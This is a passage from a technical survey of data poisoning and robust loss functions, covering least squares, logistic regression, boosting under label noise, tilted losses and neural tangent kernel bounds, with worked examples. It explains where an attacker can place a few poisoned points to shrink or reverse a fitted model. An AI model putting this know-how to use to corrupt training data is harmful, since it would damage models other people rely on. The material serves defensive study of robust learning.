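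Their inputs are Gaussian for every point, so there are no leverage attacks. A fraction ε of the targets are outliers, which have their own noise level and may follow a scaled-down version of the true relationship, or none at all. They measure both the generalisation error, which is the error in predicting new data that contain the same kind of outliers, and the estimation error, which is the distance from the true coefficients. The estimation error matters more to somebody worried about poisoning.

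With enough data, all three losses find the right direction for the coefficients but the wrong length. If 30% of the targets are unrelated to the inputs, the least-squares coefficients settle at 70% of their true size, however much data there is, because the outliers pull them toward zero. For absolute loss with unlimited data and no penalty, a short calculation gives about 85% when the noise variance is 5 for the outliers and 1 for the clean points. Removing this shrinkage requires either knowing the correct length or having a clean data set to calibrate on. Under absolute loss, the shrinkage would fade if the outliers' noise variance were larger, so moderate outliers bias a robust loss most.

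The same calculations show when robust losses have little or no advantage. In one example, with ten data points per coefficient and 30% outliers, the best Huber threshold becomes infinite once the outliers are less noisy than the clean points, which makes Huber loss the same as squared loss. For rare but very noisy outliers, the advantage of Huber loss over squared loss in generalisation error appears to shrink as the data set grows. This is consistent with the one-point calculations, where the attacker could make the target arbitrarily extreme. Here the outliers have a fixed variance, and their noise averages out with enough clean data.

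The proofs of these formulas needed convexity, so the formulas did not cover redescending losses. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement, subject to a stability condition that can be checked from the equations. In its comparison on contaminated data, with each loss at its best settings, Tukey loss has a lower estimation error than Huber, Cauchy or squared loss. Simulations agree closely with the predictions.

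This is good evidence that the best fit under Tukey loss is a good fit, but weaker evidence that anyone can find it. The proof constructs an algorithm that reaches the minimum, but the algorithm starts from a mixture of noise and the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice. The theory also requires a small extra term that makes Tukey loss grow again for large residuals, so the loss in the theorem isn't strictly bounded. Vilucchio and colleagues expect the term to make a negligible difference when it is small enough.

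### One wrong label among a hundred

In classification, the margin replaces the residual. The table shows how strongly a point pulls its score towards its own label.

| Loss | Strength of pull at margin m | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (halved) | 1 − m | −1 | 1 | 11 |
| Hinge | 1 below a margin of 1, then 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^m) | 0.12 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
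| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.14 | 1 | 22,026 |
| Sigmoid | e^m / (1 + e^m)² | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

Hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is 1 − m for margins m below 1 and zero otherwise. Sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + e^m), which approaches 0 for confidently correct answers and 1 for confidently wrong ones. Squared loss penalizes a point with a margin of 2 for being too correct and pulls its margin back down. For very wrong points, logistic loss behaves like absolute loss or the outer part of Huber loss, with a pull that levels off at 1.

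A data set has 100 points at x = 1, 90 labelled +1 and 10 labelled −1. The model has a slope b and no intercept, so its score at x = 1 is b. The best slope is 0.8 under squared loss, log 9 = 2.197 under logistic loss and half of that, 1.099, under exponential loss. These slopes differ only because the losses put the score on different scales. Each translates into the same probability of 0.9 for the label +1, which is the observed share.

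The table gives the slope after adding one point with the label −1 and, in brackets, the probability that slope implies at x = 1.

| Position of the added point | Squared | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.800 (0.90) | 2.197 (0.90) | 1.099 (0.90) |
| x = 1 | 0.782 (0.89) | 2.102 (0.89) | 1.051 (0.89) |
| x = 5 | 0.600 (0.80) | 1.735 (0.85) | 0.431 (0.70) |
| x = 20 | 0.120 (0.56) | 0.847 (0.70) | 0.065 (0.53) |

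At x = 1, the added point is the classification counterpart of a vertical outlier, and all three losses give the same probability, the new share of 90 out of 101. They give different probabilities only when the point also has leverage.

Under logistic loss, the added point at x = 20 is badly misclassified, so its pull on the score is almost exactly 1 and its pull on the slope is about 20. The clean points pull the slope the other way with a total strength of 100 × (0.9 − p), where p is the fitted probability at x = 1. The two pulls balance at p = 0.7, which gives a slope of log(7/3), or 0.847. Under exponential loss, the point's pull would be enormous at the old slope, so the slope has to fall until the point's margin is only about −1.3.

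The fit keeps 39% of its slope under logistic loss (cross-entropy), 15% under squared loss and 6% under exponential loss. Logistic loss reacts less than squared loss to the same point, on the same model and task, because its derivative is bounded. But losing 61% of the slope is still a large effect for one bad point in 101. In the influence function, a bad point has more effect when the clean points supply less curvature. Under logistic loss, each point's curvature is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, so the 100 clean points supply a total of only 9, compared with 100 under halved squared loss.

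None of these slopes changes a predicted label at x = 1, because all are positive. For that the slope has to change sign, and it does so at the same place for every loss in the example. At b = 0 every score is zero, so every margin is zero, and every point has the same loss derivative, L′(0), whatever its label or position. The derivative of the total loss with respect to the slope is then L′(0) times the sum of label × input:

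L′(0) × (90 − 10 − x₀) = L′(0) × (80 − x₀)

L′(0) is negative, since a larger margin lowers the loss. If x₀ is below 80, the total loss falls as b rises from zero, and because the total is convex, its minimum is at a positive slope. If x₀ is above 80, the same argument puts the minimum at a negative slope. L′(0) is −1 for halved squared loss and exponential loss and −0.5 for logistic loss, but this value only scales the expression, so it doesn't affect where the fitted slope changes sign. With hinge loss, the slope also changes sign at 80, but it stays at exactly 1 until x₀ reaches 80 and then drops to −1/x₀.

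The argument applies to any convex loss of the margin that slopes downwards at zero. The choice of such a loss changes how confident the poisoned classifier is, but here it can't change how far away a single point must be to reverse the predictions.

### Logistic regression breaks down towards zero

The slope is negative past x₀ = 80, but no added point, however remote, takes it below −0.01 under squared, logistic or exponential loss. As x₀ grows further, the slope returns towards zero. Unlike an extreme regression target, a label of −1 requires only that the score be negative, or equal −1 under squared loss, and a very small slope achieves this at a remote input. The slope also shrinks under squared loss, so the shrinkage comes from the labels, not from cross-entropy.

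Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, prove that logistic regression behaves this way in general, correcting an earlier claim that extreme added points could send the coefficients to infinity. The proof requires only that the classes overlap in the original data, so that no line separates them perfectly. With all the coefficients at zero, every point has a loss of log 2, so n original and m added points have a total loss of (n + m) × log 2 wherever the added points are. If the coefficients became very large, the overlap would put at least one original point on the wrong side by a wide margin, and its loss alone would exceed that total. Such coefficients therefore can't be the best fit, and the limit on their size depends only on the original data and on m.

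Shrinking the slopes to zero is much easier. In a model with p coefficients including the intercept, 2(p − 1) added points are always enough to bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero. With one input, that is two points. The bound doesn't depend on n, so the breakdown point tends to zero as the data set grows, as it does for least squares. A model with zero slopes predicts the same probability whatever the inputs.

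An attacker who replaces points instead of adding them can send the coefficients to infinity by altering enough of the overlapping points to make the classes perfectly separable. Croux and colleagues credit this result to Christmann, who showed that the number of points required is the same for every sensible method, robust or not. Because that number can't be used to compare methods, Croux and colleagues count added points instead.

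A small medical data set illustrates the effect. In it, the volume and rate of air breathed in predict whether blood vessels in the fingers constrict. The 39 observations give slopes of 5.22 and 4.63. Adding a single point far enough out on the wrong side brings both slopes close to zero and the share of correct classifications close to 50%. A point added equally far out on the right side changes almost nothing, because its large margin leaves it with almost no pull on the fit.

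In their simulation, adding 11 bad leverage points to samples of 100 reduced two slopes of 0.141 to about 0.024 on average. The share of original points classified correctly fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%, so someone watching accuracy alone might not notice. Standard errors usually reveal exploding coefficients by exploding too, but they give no such warning when coefficients shrink to zero.

Their remedy again uses the inputs. They measure how remote each point's inputs are, using estimates of centre and spread that resist outliers, and give the most remote points zero weight. In the same simulation, the slopes then stayed within 0.007 of their true values on average. But on clean data the mean squared error is about twice as large, because the method also discards good leverage points.

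Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, also found independently that wrong labels and extreme inputs can both distort a logistic regression fit. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) shows five and then ten outliers shrinking a logistic slope, and notes that a lasso penalty may then drop a relevant variable from the model.

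Robust methods do not reliably fix this either when there are many inputs. *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) tested two versions of an established trimming method on 100 examples with 100 or 200 inputs, and both often had larger errors than the non-robust logistic lasso. The paper suggests that high-leverage outliers are the hard case for existing methods at that scale.

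### The price of a bounded classification loss

In theory, a loss with a ceiling avoids the reversal at x₀ = 80. With sigmoid loss on the same 100 points, the total is lowest when the slope b is as large as possible, because the ceiling limits the loss from getting all ten minority labels wrong. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) notes that the expected value of sigmoid loss keeps falling as the score grows and never reaches a minimum. Limiting b to between −10 and 10 gives a definite best slope of 10, with a total loss of about 10.

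If one point with the label −1 is added at x = 100, it contributes its maximum loss of 1 at a slope of 10, raising the total to about 11. At any slope of zero or below, the original points alone contribute at least 50. The best slope is therefore still 10, and the same comparison holds for a single added point at any distance. It takes about forty remote points to change the outcome. By this stage, the fits under the convex losses have all reversed, with slopes slightly below zero.

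But the derivative at b = 0 obeys the same formula as before, since all margins are zero there and all points have equal weight. With x₀ = 100, the total loss falls as b becomes negative, so descent from zero moves in the wrong direction. It soon stops, at a slope of about −0.0096, where the added point fits better and its pull has weakened enough to balance that of the other points. The total loss at this local minimum is 50.5, against 11 at the best slope, and the model misclassifies 90 of the 101 points. Descent from the logistic fit, which has a slope of −0.004, ends in the same place.

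In this example, any start above about 0.01 leads to the right answer. In a model with many coefficients, though, nobody knows in advance which starts will do so, and zero is a natural place to begin.

Flat regions cause a separate problem. *Ranking via Robust Binary Classification and Parallel Parameter Estimation in Large-Scale Data* (2014) explains that a loss which levels off to a constant has almost no gradient over much of the parameter space, so a gradient method has little information about which way to move. The Tukey fit that never left −46.67 is an extreme case of this.

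Bounded losses can still work well when the bad labels are scattered rather than placed to do damage. *On the Online Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Convex and Non-convex Optimizations* (2015) trained linear classifiers with sigmoid and logistic loss on synthetic and real data. The two losses did about equally well on clean labels, and sigmoid loss did better when some labels were flipped. With sigmoid loss, the training method converges to a stationary point, which could be a local minimum like the one at −0.0096.

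## What exponentiating the loss does

Exponentiating a loss can strengthen or weaken an outlier's influence, depending on the sign in the exponent. Cross-entropy for two classes is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so e^(loss) is 1 + e^(−margin). Minimising its average is the same as minimising the average exponential loss, e^(−margin), because adding 1 doesn't change which fit is best. With a minus sign, e^(−loss) is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Maximising its average is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss, which is 1 minus that probability. Cross-entropy's sensitivity to outliers is therefore between that of exponential loss, whose gradient grows exponentially as a point is more badly misclassified, and that of sigmoid loss, which is bounded.

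### AdaBoost's weights

AdaBoost adds up simple rules, such as whether one feature exceeds a threshold, each multiplied by a coefficient. All examples start with equal weight. In each round, AdaBoost picks a rule with a low weighted error and sets its coefficient to ½ log((1 − error)/error). It then multiplies an example's weight by e^(coefficient) if the rule got the example wrong, and by e^(−coefficient) if the rule got it right. After any number of rounds, an example's weight is proportional to e^(−margin), which is also how strongly the example pulls on the fit under exponential loss.

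Suppose one of 100 examples has the wrong label, and AdaBoost keeps finding rules with a weighted error of 30% that disagree with that label. Each such round multiplies the example's share of the total weight by 1/(2 × 0.3), or 5/3. The share starts at 1% and reaches 36% after seven rounds. In the next round, a rule with a weighted error of 30% has to agree with the wrong label, because disagreeing would make its error at least 36%. That round cuts the share to about a quarter, so such rules can then disagree with the label again.

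After the first seven rounds, the example's margin is about −3, and its weight is 19 times that of an example with a margin of zero. LogitBoost, a booster that uses logistic loss, would give it only 1.9 times the weight of a zero-margin example, because logistic weights are 0.5 at a margin of zero and never exceed 1. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, attributes LogitBoost's better tolerance of wrong labels to this limit. MadaBoost, another boosting variant, also caps the weights at 1, using a loss that is linear for misclassified examples.

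### Random label noise and convex boosters

Capping the weights does not always help, even against noise that is not adversarial. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) consider labels that flip independently, each with the same probability below one half. Their theorem covers every convex, nonincreasing loss of the margin that tends to zero for large margins and has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero. The exponential, logistic and MadaBoost losses all meet these conditions.

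For any such loss and any noise rate above zero, they construct a data set that a linear score classifies perfectly. Once noise is added, the linear score with the lowest expected loss misclassifies half of the original examples. Stopping the booster early, after any chosen number of rounds, does not prevent this. Limiting the total size of the coefficients in advance does not prevent it either, although the error is then arbitrarily close to one half rather than exactly half.

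The data set has four examples, all labelled +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The score of a point (x₁, x₂) is ax₁ + bx₂. Without noise, any positive a with b = 0 classifies all four examples correctly.

Now suppose γ is 0.01 and 10% of the labels at each point are flipped. Under logistic loss, direct calculation gives a best fit of a = 2.32 and b = 18.8. The score at (0.01, −0.01) is −0.16, so both examples there are misclassified.

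The cause is leverage. Scoring the other three examples confidently from the first coordinate alone would require a to be in the hundreds, which would give each flipped copy of (1, 0) a loss in the hundreds. The best fit therefore keeps a small and relies on b. The example at (0.01, 0.05) pulls b upwards and outweighs the two at (0.01, −0.01), because its second coordinate is five times as large as theirs. Although the noise is random, it turns a tenth of the copies of (1, 0) from good leverage points into bad ones.

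Exponential loss gets the same two examples wrong. Squared loss, which the theorem excludes because it rises again for large margins, gets them wrong even when the labels are clean. Sigmoid loss gets both right, because its expected total over the four examples approaches 0.4 as a grows with b = 0, whereas any fit that misclassifies the pair has a total of at least 1.2.

Long and Servedio prove that a bad data set exists for each loss and noise rate, which is much weaker than proving that convex boosters fail on typical data. They also leave open whether convex boosters can tolerate noise below a rate that depends on the clean data's margin. Some boosters that avoid extreme weights can tolerate even malicious noise at such rates.

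They also tested a version of the construction with binary features and a label noise rate of 10%. Over 100 data sets, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, so capping the weights helped only a little.

### Convex losses or linear models

Although many later papers summarised the theorem as a failure of convex losses, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, blame the linear model. They start from the fact that cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. With 10% of the labels flipped, the true probability of +1 is 0.9 at all four examples. A model that could output 0.9 at each of them would do so under cross-entropy, and would label them all correctly.

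A linear score cannot predict 0.9 everywhere, because it would need the value log 9, or about 2.2, at three different positions, and no choice of a and b gives that. A decision tree can do it without any splits. Mansour and colleagues designed a booster that handles several kinds of model, including linear scores, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and ran it on the noisy data with four proper losses. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers always recovered the right probabilities, but linear scores failed under every loss once γ was small enough.

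The example favors trees because all the clean labels are the same, so a constant prediction is correct. But the paper also proves more generally that, with a symmetric loss, noise below one half doesn't change the predicted label at any leaf of a tree. This assumes that the training data represent the whole distribution. In a finite sample, noise can easily change the predicted label at a leaf that holds only one or two examples.

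In the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) blame neither the loss nor the algorithm for the failure. That goes a little too far, since replacing logistic loss with sigmoid loss also repairs the best linear fit on the four points. The failure needs both a convex loss and a restricted model. Long and Servedio had already remarked that a booster free to choose any function could give all its errors the same low loss by classifying everything with the same low confidence. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about flexible models such as neural networks.

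### Boosters that give up on examples

Freund keeps the linear score and changes the loss. His algorithm, RobustBoost, weights each example by a bell-shaped function of its margin, so examples with large positive or large negative margins get little weight. This function changes during training, and by the end the loss is close to a step function that gives the same penalty to every example whose margin is below a chosen target.

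He tested it on two problems. The first consists of 10 data sets of 800 examples each, built on Long and Servedio's pattern with 21 binary features. The second is a synthetic problem from Mease and Wyner with 2,000 training examples, where the label depends on whether the first five of 20 inputs add up to at least 2.5. The table gives the percentage of errors against the clean labels, on the training examples for the first problem and on new examples for the second.

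| Problem | Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio | 10% | 24.3 | 22.6 | 0.9 |
| Mease and Wyner | 10% | 11.5 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Mease and Wyner | 20% | 15.6 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

On the first problem, LogitBoost's bounded weights hardly improve on AdaBoost, and most of the gain comes from giving up convexity. On the second problem, which was not designed to defeat convex losses, LogitBoost achieves more than half of RobustBoost's gain at 10% noise and almost half at 20%. RobustBoost's 0.9% error on the first problem also depends on the target margin, since the error was 5.5% with a target of zero.

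Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, repeated the first problem at higher noise rates. With 30% of the labels flipped, the convex boosters AdaBoost and LogitBoost both had a test error of 24% against the clean labels, compared with 12% for RobustBoost and 9% for its predecessor BrownBoost. With a wider margin in the clean data, the errors fell to 12% for AdaBoost, 11% for LogitBoost, 3% for RobustBoost and 4% for BrownBoost.

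The differences were much smaller on real data. On a set of satellite images with 20% noise and about 1,100 training examples, AdaBoost had an area under the ROC curve of 0.946 and RobustBoost had 0.966, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the two classes. With clean labels and four times as many examples, AdaBoost did slightly better than RobustBoost.

Both non-convex boosters need a target for the share of examples to stop trying to fit, and a bad guess harms the fit. On the synthetic problem with 20% noise, a target of 18% left 34% of the clean labels misclassified in training, while a target of 22% left none. A defender rarely knows the poison fraction that precisely. Cheamanunkul and colleagues therefore start the target at zero and raise it whenever training stalls, and the test results above come from this version.

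### Weights in a tilted average

To find each point's pull under a tilted loss, differentiate (1/t) × log[average of e^(t × loss)] with respect to a parameter. The logarithm contributes 1 divided by the average of e^(t × loss), and each exponential contributes t × e^(t × loss) × (derivative of that point's loss). The factor t cancels against 1/t, which leaves a weighted sum of the ordinary derivatives, with the weights

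weight of point i = e^(t × loss of i) / (sum of e^(t × loss) over all points)

Suppose we have nine values of 0 and one of 10, and we estimate a single number m with squared loss. At the best m, the weighted residuals sum to zero, so m is the weighted average of the values, which is 10 times the outlier's weight. That weight depends on m, so we have to solve for m numerically.

| Tilt t | Outlier's weight | Estimate m |
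|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| −0.01 | 0.043 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.175 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| towards infinity | 0.5 | 5 |

As t grows, the estimate approaches the midpoint between the two extremes, because in the limit only the largest loss matters. Adding more zeros does not change this limit. With 9,999 zeros and one 10, the ordinary mean is 0.001, but the estimate still approaches 5. Li and colleagues use positive tilts for fairness, to stop a model from neglecting a small group with high losses. Positive tilts also give a poisoned outlier much more influence than the ordinary average does.

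The right tilt depends on the units of the loss. If the ten values were measured in units a tenth as large, the squared losses would be 100 times greater, and a tilt of −0.001 would have the same effect as −0.1 does here.

At t = −0.1 the estimate in the table is the best fit, but the tilted loss has a second local minimum at about 9.996, where the outlier fits almost perfectly and the nine zeros have almost no weight. The loss is about 23 there and about 1.05 at the best fit. A downhill search ends near 10 if it starts above about 6.4 and near 0 if it starts below. In this case, a search that starts from the ordinary mean of 1 therefore reaches the best fit.

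*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) shows where the second minimum comes from. The curvature of a tilted loss is the weighted average of the points' curvatures plus t times the weighted variance of their derivatives. Variance is never negative, so a positive tilt preserves strong convexity, while a negative tilt can destroy it. In the ten-value example, the curvature is 2 + 400t × w(1 − w), where w is the outlier's weight. At t = −0.1, this is negative when w is between about 0.05 and 0.95.

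For a negative tilt, the logarithm and the factor 1/t change the value of the objective but not the location of its minimum. Minimising the tilted loss is therefore the same as minimising the average of 1 − e^(−|t| × loss), which never exceeds 1 for any point. With squared loss and t = −0.5, this is 1 − e^(−r²/2) for a residual r, which is the Welsch loss at scale 1. Li and colleagues note this equivalence, calling the loss exponential squared loss. So negatively tilting a least-squares fit is the same as using an established redescending loss. With cross-entropy, a tilt of −1 gives sigmoid loss and a tilt of +1 gives the exponential loss of AdaBoost.

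### Tests on noisy targets and labels

Li and colleagues used a tilt of −2 in all their robustness tests. For regression, they trained a linear model to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing a share of the training targets with random numbers. The table gives the root mean squared error on clean test data. The last row shows the error from training with squared loss on only the uncorrupted examples, which requires knowing which targets are bad.

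| Training loss | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Absolute | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Huber | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| Squared, tilt −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Squared, clean examples only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

At 20% corruption, all the robust losses do well. At 40%, only the tilted loss is close to the last row, and at 80%, absolute and Huber loss are no better than squared loss. The result at 80% depends on the random targets having no structure. In a two-dimensional test where the bad points had their own pattern, Li and colleagues found that the tilted fit could follow that pattern at 80% corruption.

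The classification experiment used a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after some of the labels were replaced at random. The generalised cross-entropy baseline is another loss that gives more weight to examples the model already fits well. The figures are test accuracies.

| Training method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 71.9% | 28.4% |
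| Generalised cross-entropy | 80.5% | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| Cross-entropy, tilt −2 | 79.5% | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| Cross-entropy, clean examples only | 82.8% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

The network and the task are the same in every row, so the differences reflect the training method. They are small at 20% noise, where tilting adds two percentage points. At 80% noise, tilting adds 17 points, but unlike in the regression test, the result is still far below what training on the clean examples alone would give.

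Tilting works much better when the bad labels come from identifiable sources. In another test on the same photographs, 20 simulated annotators always gave the right label and 80 labelled at random. Li and colleagues tilted each annotator's average loss instead of the loss on each example, and accuracy reached 82.5%, the same as with the random annotators removed. A single example may have a high loss just because it is difficult, but high losses across many of an annotator's examples are good evidence that the annotator is unreliable.

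A negative tilt can also suppress rare but correct examples, since these often have high losses too. To counter this, one experiment combined a tilt of −2 on single examples with a tilt of +50 between classes, using an HIV data set with one rare example for every 20 common ones and 30% of the labels reshuffled. Accuracy on the rare class rose from 24% under ordinary training to 78%, and overall accuracy rose from 83% to 90%. Using the positive tilt assumes that a class's high losses are legitimate, so an attacker who could concentrate poison in a rare class might benefit from it.

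### Choosing the tilt

Aminian and colleagues bound the gap between a negatively tilted training loss and the ordinary expected loss on new data. Even if the loss is unbounded, the gap shrinks like 1/√n for n training examples, provided the loss has a finite second moment and the tilt shrinks towards zero at the same rate.

When the training data are contaminated, the bound gains a term proportional to the total variation distance between the clean and contaminated distributions, divided by t². This distance is small when the poison fraction is small, however extreme the poisoned points are. No comparable bound holds for the plain average of an unbounded loss. But the new term also grows exponentially with the losses on the contaminated data, so the theorem does not give a single guarantee that covers arbitrarily extreme outliers.

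A more negative tilt reduces the 1/t² part of the bound and enlarges other parts, so an intermediate tilt minimises the bound. Aminian and colleagues use that value as a data-driven choice of tilt. In a logistic regression with 1,000 training examples, they added Gaussian outliers equal to 35% of the training set. The expected loss on clean data was 0.30 with ordinary training, 0.20 with the chosen tilt of −3.33 and 0.16 with the best tilt from a grid search. With outliers equal to 17.6% of the training set, the three losses were 0.22, 0.16 and 0.15.

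The rule requires the distance between the clean and contaminated distributions, which a defender facing unknown poison can only estimate. The theory also calls for a more negative tilt as contamination increases, but the chosen tilts went from −4.91 at 17.6% contamination to −1.93 at 52.5%.

When data arrive one example at a time, the tilt disappears, because (1/t) × log(e^(t × loss)) for a single example is just the loss. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, drop the logarithm, which multiplies each ordinary update by e^(t × loss). They tested this on a stream in which 90% of the points lay around one line and 10% around a parallel line four units higher. With t = −0.5 the fit settled on the main line, and with t = +0.5 it ended up between the two.

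For a point four units from the fitted line, the squared loss is 16, so the multiplier is e^(−8), or about 0.0003, at the negative tilt and about 3,000 at the positive one. To keep training stable with the positive tilt, Yıldırım and colleagues had to make the steps a hundred times smaller. The batch version divides by the total weight so that the weights add up to 1, but dropping the logarithm removes that division. With a negative tilt, a model that starts far from all the data can therefore have multipliers close to zero on every example and hardly move.

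## Theorems about poisoned neural networks

A neural network is trained in small steps, and there is a formula for the effect of one step, although there is generally none for the network's best fit.

Let g(x) be the list of rates at which the prediction f(x) changes with each parameter of the network. A gradient step on a point x₀ changes the parameters by −(step size) × (loss derivative at x₀) × g(x₀). Multiplying this by g(x), entry by entry, and adding up gives the first-order change in the prediction at any other input x:

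change in f(x) ≈ −(step size) × (loss derivative at x₀) × K(x, x₀), where K(x, x₀) = g(x)′g(x₀)

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity between two inputs. The loss derivative, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the error factor, sets the strength of the push from x₀, and K sets how much that push changes the output at x.

### Local and global effects

For a line through the origin, the only parameter is the slope, so g(x) is x and K is x × x₀. If the step size times the loss derivative is −1, a step on x₀ = 10 raises the prediction there by 100 and lowers the prediction at x = −5 by 50. The effect grows with an input's distance from the origin, so no input is too far away to be affected.

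In other models, similarity fades with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which *Fit without fear* writes as e^(−distance²/2). Its width is 1, so the effect of a step falls to 0.61 of its full size at distance 1 and to 0.011 at distance 3.

A network with two ReLU units falls between these two. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. One unit responds to positive x and the other to negative x, and all four weights are 1 or −1, chosen so that f(x) = x. The table gives the change in the prediction after the same step on x₀ = 10.

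| Prediction at | Line | Two ReLU units | Gaussian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10 | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| x = 11 | 110 | 220 | 0.61 |
| x = 13 | 130 | 260 | 0.011 |
| x = −5 | −50 | 0 | 0.00 |

The ReLU network shields the negative inputs completely and the positive ones not at all. Real networks have many more units, but several features make them less local than the Gaussian column. A constant added at the output has a rate of 1 at every input, so it adds 1 to K for every pair of points. Depth also makes inputs more alike. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, use a formula for the angle between two inputs after a wide ReLU layer with random weights. By that formula, the cosine between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

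K also changes as the parameters change. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes this as the network's measure of similarity changing during training. In very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small steps, K stays almost constant. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the constant K as a simplification whose main fault is that it leaves out the learning of new features.

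Locality limits how far the damage spreads but not its size. Suppose a model with Gaussian similarity exactly fits a point whose residual was −1000, and no other data nearby constrain the fit. The prediction falls by 607 at distance 1 from that point and still by 11 at distance 3.

### Bounded derivatives and unbounded features

In a classifier with several classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target. With the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier three-class example, the derivatives are 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91 if the third class is correct. Each derivative stays between −1 and 1 however wrong the classifier is, whereas the derivative of a squared loss on a numerical target has no limit.

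The gradient for the last layer's weights is the loss derivative times the features (the previous layer's outputs), so it grows with the length of the feature vector even when the derivative stays the same. With a derivative of −0.91, the gradient for the third class's weights has length 9.1 if the feature vector has length 10, and 910 if it has length 1,000. This is the same effect as leverage in least squares, with the features in place of the inputs.

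For wide networks, one can turn this into a bound on the final fit. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) add to the training loss a penalty of β/2 times the squared distance of the parameters from their starting values. They prove that, under cross-entropy, a wide enough network then stays close throughout training to a model that is linear in its parameters and has a constant K. The calculations for linear models apply to this model, with g(x) in place of the inputs.

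Take two classes and add one point to such a model. The new point pulls on the parameters with a strength of at most √K(x₀, x₀), because its loss derivative is at most 1 in size. The penalty resists with a curvature of β, and the convex losses of the other points can only add to that. The parameters therefore move by at most √K(x₀, x₀)/β, and the score at any x moves by at most

√(K(x, x) × K(x₀, x₀)) / β

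Under the Gaussian similarity, K(x₀, x₀) is 1 wherever x₀ lies, so one bad label can't move any score by more than 1/β. For a line, K(x₀, x₀) is x₀², so the bound grows with the point's distance from zero. Under squared loss, the derivative is the residual instead of being at most 1, so an extreme target removes the bound for either similarity. Limiting the damage from any one point therefore requires both a bounded loss derivative and a bounded K(x₀, x₀). The theorem behind these results assumes a network wide enough for the given data set, so it doesn't cover a network whose width stays fixed as the points become more extreme.

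Normalisation acts on the second condition. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales each example's features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 100 features, the vector then has length 10 whatever its original size, and the gradient for one class in a last layer fed by these features has length at most 10. Learned scale factors can increase both lengths. The vector's direction can still vary, though, so a point can lie in a direction where no clean point opposes it.

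Standardising a column of the data set is different because the outlier affects the mean and standard deviation. One point among 21 can lie at most √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations from the mean. As the outlier becomes more extreme, its standardised value approaches that limit and the other 20 values move closer together.

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen threshold. Its effect on poisoned points depends on whether it is applied to the batch's average gradient or to each example's gradient before averaging. Suppose nine clean points in a batch each have a gradient of 1 and a poisoned one has a gradient of −1000. The average is −99.1, and clipping it to a length of 1 gives −1, a full-sized step in the wrong direction. Clipping each example first gives an average of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which points in the right direction.

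Even when each example's gradient is clipped, a confidently misclassified point still pulls on the fit as strongly as any other point. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) reports an earlier finding that, on a linear model, clipping the parameter gradient is equivalent to clipping the derivative with respect to the scores, and that outliers keep their influence. The suggested remedy is to clip the derivative with respect to the predicted probability instead. If the correct class has probability p, that derivative is −1/p, and multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives the derivative with respect to the score. When p is 0.001, the pull on the score is 0.999 without clipping and about 0.01 with 1/p capped at 10. This clipping therefore turns cross-entropy into a redescending loss. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) credits a loss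 of this kind, partially Huberised cross-entropy, to Menon and colleagues.

### Breakdown under endless training

*Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (Werner, 2022) extends the breakdown point to neural networks, defining it as the smallest fraction of altered training examples that can make the network's weights grow without limit if training can run for any number of epochs (passes through the data).

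His first proposition concerns regression networks with an unbounded output, trained with an unbounded loss whose derivative doesn't return to zero for large errors. If the attacker can alter targets, the breakdown point is 1/n, the same as for a least-squares line. Neither a penalty on the weights nor gradient clipping changes this.

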